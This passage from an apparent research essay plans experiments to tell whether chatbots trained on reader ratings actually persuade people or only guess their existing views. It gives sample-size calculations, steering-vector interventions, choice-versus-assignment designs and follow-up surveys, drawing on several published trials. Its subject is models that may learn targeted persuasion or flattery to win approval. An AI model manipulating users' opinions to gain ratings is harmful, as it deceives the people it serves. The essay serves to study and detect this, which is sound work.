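Suppose researchers want to detect the 0.43 percentage points that a profile added in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

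$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinions and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives $z_{\beta} = 0.84$. With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale,

$$n = \frac{2 \times 20^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.43^2} \approx 34{,}000.$$

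If opinions were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 30, each group would need about 76,000.

Adjusting for people's prior opinions greatly reduces the sample needed, because most of the variation between people after a response was there before it. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that compared separate groups, adjusting for earlier answers made standard errors 31% to 48% smaller, with a median of 41%. The sample needed is proportional to the square of the standard error, so the median reduction cuts it to $0.59^2 \approx 35\%$ of its former size, or about 12,000 per group.

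That saving is too optimistic if asking for opinions beforehand also shrinks the effect by a fifth, because detecting the smaller effect would take about 18,500 people per group. But Hackenburg and colleagues asked beforehand, so 0.43 points may already be the reduced effect. In that case 12,000 per group is right, and a trial that asked only afterwards would need about 22,000 to detect an effect of 0.54 points. Either way, asking beforehand cuts the required sample by nearly half.

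Other parts of the trial need far fewer people.

| Difference in opinions to detect | Size | People per group, asked only afterwards | With prior opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a persuasive conversation without a profile | 8.5pp | 90 | 30 |
| The same effect after a month, if 40% remains | 3.4pp | 540 | 190 |
| Gain from a profile | 0.43pp | 34,000 | 12,000 |
| Increase of 0.43pp in that gain through training | 0.43pp | 68,000 | 24,000 |

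(The last column leaves out any shrinkage from asking beforehand. The last row needs twice as many people per group because it compares two differences, and it has four groups instead of two.)

Testing ratings also takes relatively few participants. A swap test would need about 20 people per group to detect the guesser's fall in approval from 90% to 52%, and about 1,400 per group to detect a fall from 70% to 65%. It therefore makes sense to start by measuring ratings in a swap test and opinions in the generic and neutral groups. These would usually show whether a model relies on fit to get approval and whether it persuades people in general. Only tests of targeted persuasion require tens of thousands of participants, and most trials that varied the information a model had about its readers had fewer than a thousand.

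### Removing the model's signal of the reader

Researchers could also hide information about the reader by intervening inside the model, as Yan and colleagues did with demographic cues. In a trial with real readers, they could try the same method on a signal that separates supporters of a policy from opponents.

Each person would talk to one of three versions of the model: the unaltered one, one with the signal removed, or one with an equally large change in a random direction. The third version would show how much harm comes from interfering with the model at all. The guesser and the targeted persuader both rely on the signal, so without it both should win less approval, but only the targeted persuader should also persuade fewer people. Removing the signal leaves the reader's words intact, unlike rewriting the question, and it can keep working throughout a conversation.

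The intervention is most likely to mislead by removing too little or too much. If the model stores the reader's view in several places, approval will stay high and the model will look like a persuader. If the removed direction also carries the topic, the responses will get worse for all readers. Researchers would therefore have to check the intervention's effect on the responses before showing them to anyone.

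*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a trial is feasible. The researchers adjusted the activations of Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from colder and more formal to warmer and more relationship-seeking. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the behaviour changed in proportion to the adjustment, with little loss of coherence. Then 2,028 UK adults each talked with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

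Their intervention changed the model's manner rather than its representation of the reader, so it provides little direct evidence about reader inference. But the trial also randomised whether the model had access to a person's earlier conversations, which tests the effect of withholding information about the reader. Access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. However, the model had not been trained on those ratings, and such training might have taught it to make better use of the history.

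### Letting some readers choose

People choose which products they use, and random assignment leaves out that choice. If each of the 100 readers chose between a "yes" chatbot and a "no" chatbot according to the view they already held, and neither chatbot persuaded anybody, all 60 users of the "yes" chatbot would favour the policy and all 40 users of the "no" chatbot would oppose it. With random assignment, about 60% of each chatbot's users would favour it.

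De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, designed a trial that measures both choice and persuasion. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated tasks, a randomly selected half chose an article to read and the other half were assigned one at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were about legalising marijuana and were nearly identical, except that one opposed it and the other supported it.

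Among those who chose freely, Fox readers were more opposed to legalisation than MSNBC readers by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random half shows that little of this gap came from the articles. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people more opposed by 0.04 if they preferred the Food Network, by 0.035 if they preferred Fox and by 0.018 (not statistically significant) if they preferred MSNBC. Giving each partisan group the other side's article would have narrowed the gap from 0.16 to an estimated 0.10, which is in effect the result of a swap test.

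In a version for chatbots, everyone would first say which of several chatbots, if any, they would use for a question. Half would then get their choice and half a random chatbot. If a chatbot only attracts people who already agree with it, opinions will differ by chatbot among people who got their choice, but not among those assigned one at random. If it persuades, opinions will differ by chatbot in both halves. The design can also show whether a chatbot persuades the people who would really use it, which trials with paid participants otherwise don't show.

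Its weakness is that people don't always choose what they say they prefer. In the half that could choose, roughly one person in six picked a different article from the one they had named earlier. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated how far such people could distort the results. Without assumptions about these people's opinions, they could not distinguish any of the effects from zero. Even a difference of 0.02 between the average opinions of those who state a preference and those who act on it could eliminate the estimated effect among people who preferred the Food Network. A chatbot trial would face the same uncertainty, and would need a larger sample because it divides people by preference before comparing them.

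### Asking again later

A follow-up shows whether a change of opinion was more than a passing reaction or a wish to please the researchers. Suppose 40% of the persuader's converts still support the policy a month later, roughly the share of the effect that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Then 72 of the persuader's 100 readers are in favour, compared with 60 of the guesser's. The guesser could get 90 thumbs-ups again the next month only if it could still guess what its readers thought.

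Fading can also hide persuasion, because a persuader whose effect had worn off would look like a guesser if researchers asked only after a year. They need an immediate measurement too. If a gain from tailoring of 0.43 points on the day faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.17 points after a month, and detecting it would take some 75,000 people per group even with prior opinions. Follow-ups are realistic for measuring persuasion in general, but hardly for measuring the extra effect of a profile.

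Ratings also change with time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones. People's sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same month, and it rose faster with the warmer versions. A single-session trial would have overstated the appeal of the warmer versions and missed the growing attachment.

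Dropout can bias a follow-up if one version loses more participants than another, or different kinds of participants. But dropout need not be high. In that trial, 89% of participants completed the four weeks, and 87% of a separate group who had talked to the model only once came back a month later.

### What researchers have already run

Most of the ingredients exist, but in separate experiments.

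| Design | Already carried out | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions before and after, with a control group | Hackenburg and colleagues, with replies selected to change minds | A model trained on ratings or clicks and free to take either side |
| Hiding the reader | Hackenburg and colleagues removed profiles; Kirk and colleagues removed past conversations | Hiding what the reader's own messages reveal |
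| Swap test | Caffier and colleagues, with appeals for opposite audiences | Random swaps, a group without an appeal, and a model trained on outcomes |
| Four arms, before and after training | Hackenburg and colleagues crossed profiles with a reward model | A swapped group, and all the arms in one trial |
| Removing an internal signal | Yan and colleagues, without readers | Real readers, and a signal of their opinions |
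| Choice and assignment | De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues, with news articles | Chatbots |
| Delayed follow-up | Hackenburg and colleagues for opinions; Kirk and colleagues for ratings and attachment | A model trained on outcomes, compared with its earlier version |

Most of the missing pieces require two versions of a model, one from before training on readers' reactions and one from after. Companies have such pairs and already assign people to them at random in A/B tests, so they could add an opinion question and a group with shuffled first responses with little extra work. Outside researchers rarely get access to both versions. They could train a small open model themselves, as El and Zou did with simulated audiences, but they would need real readers' reactions to train it on.
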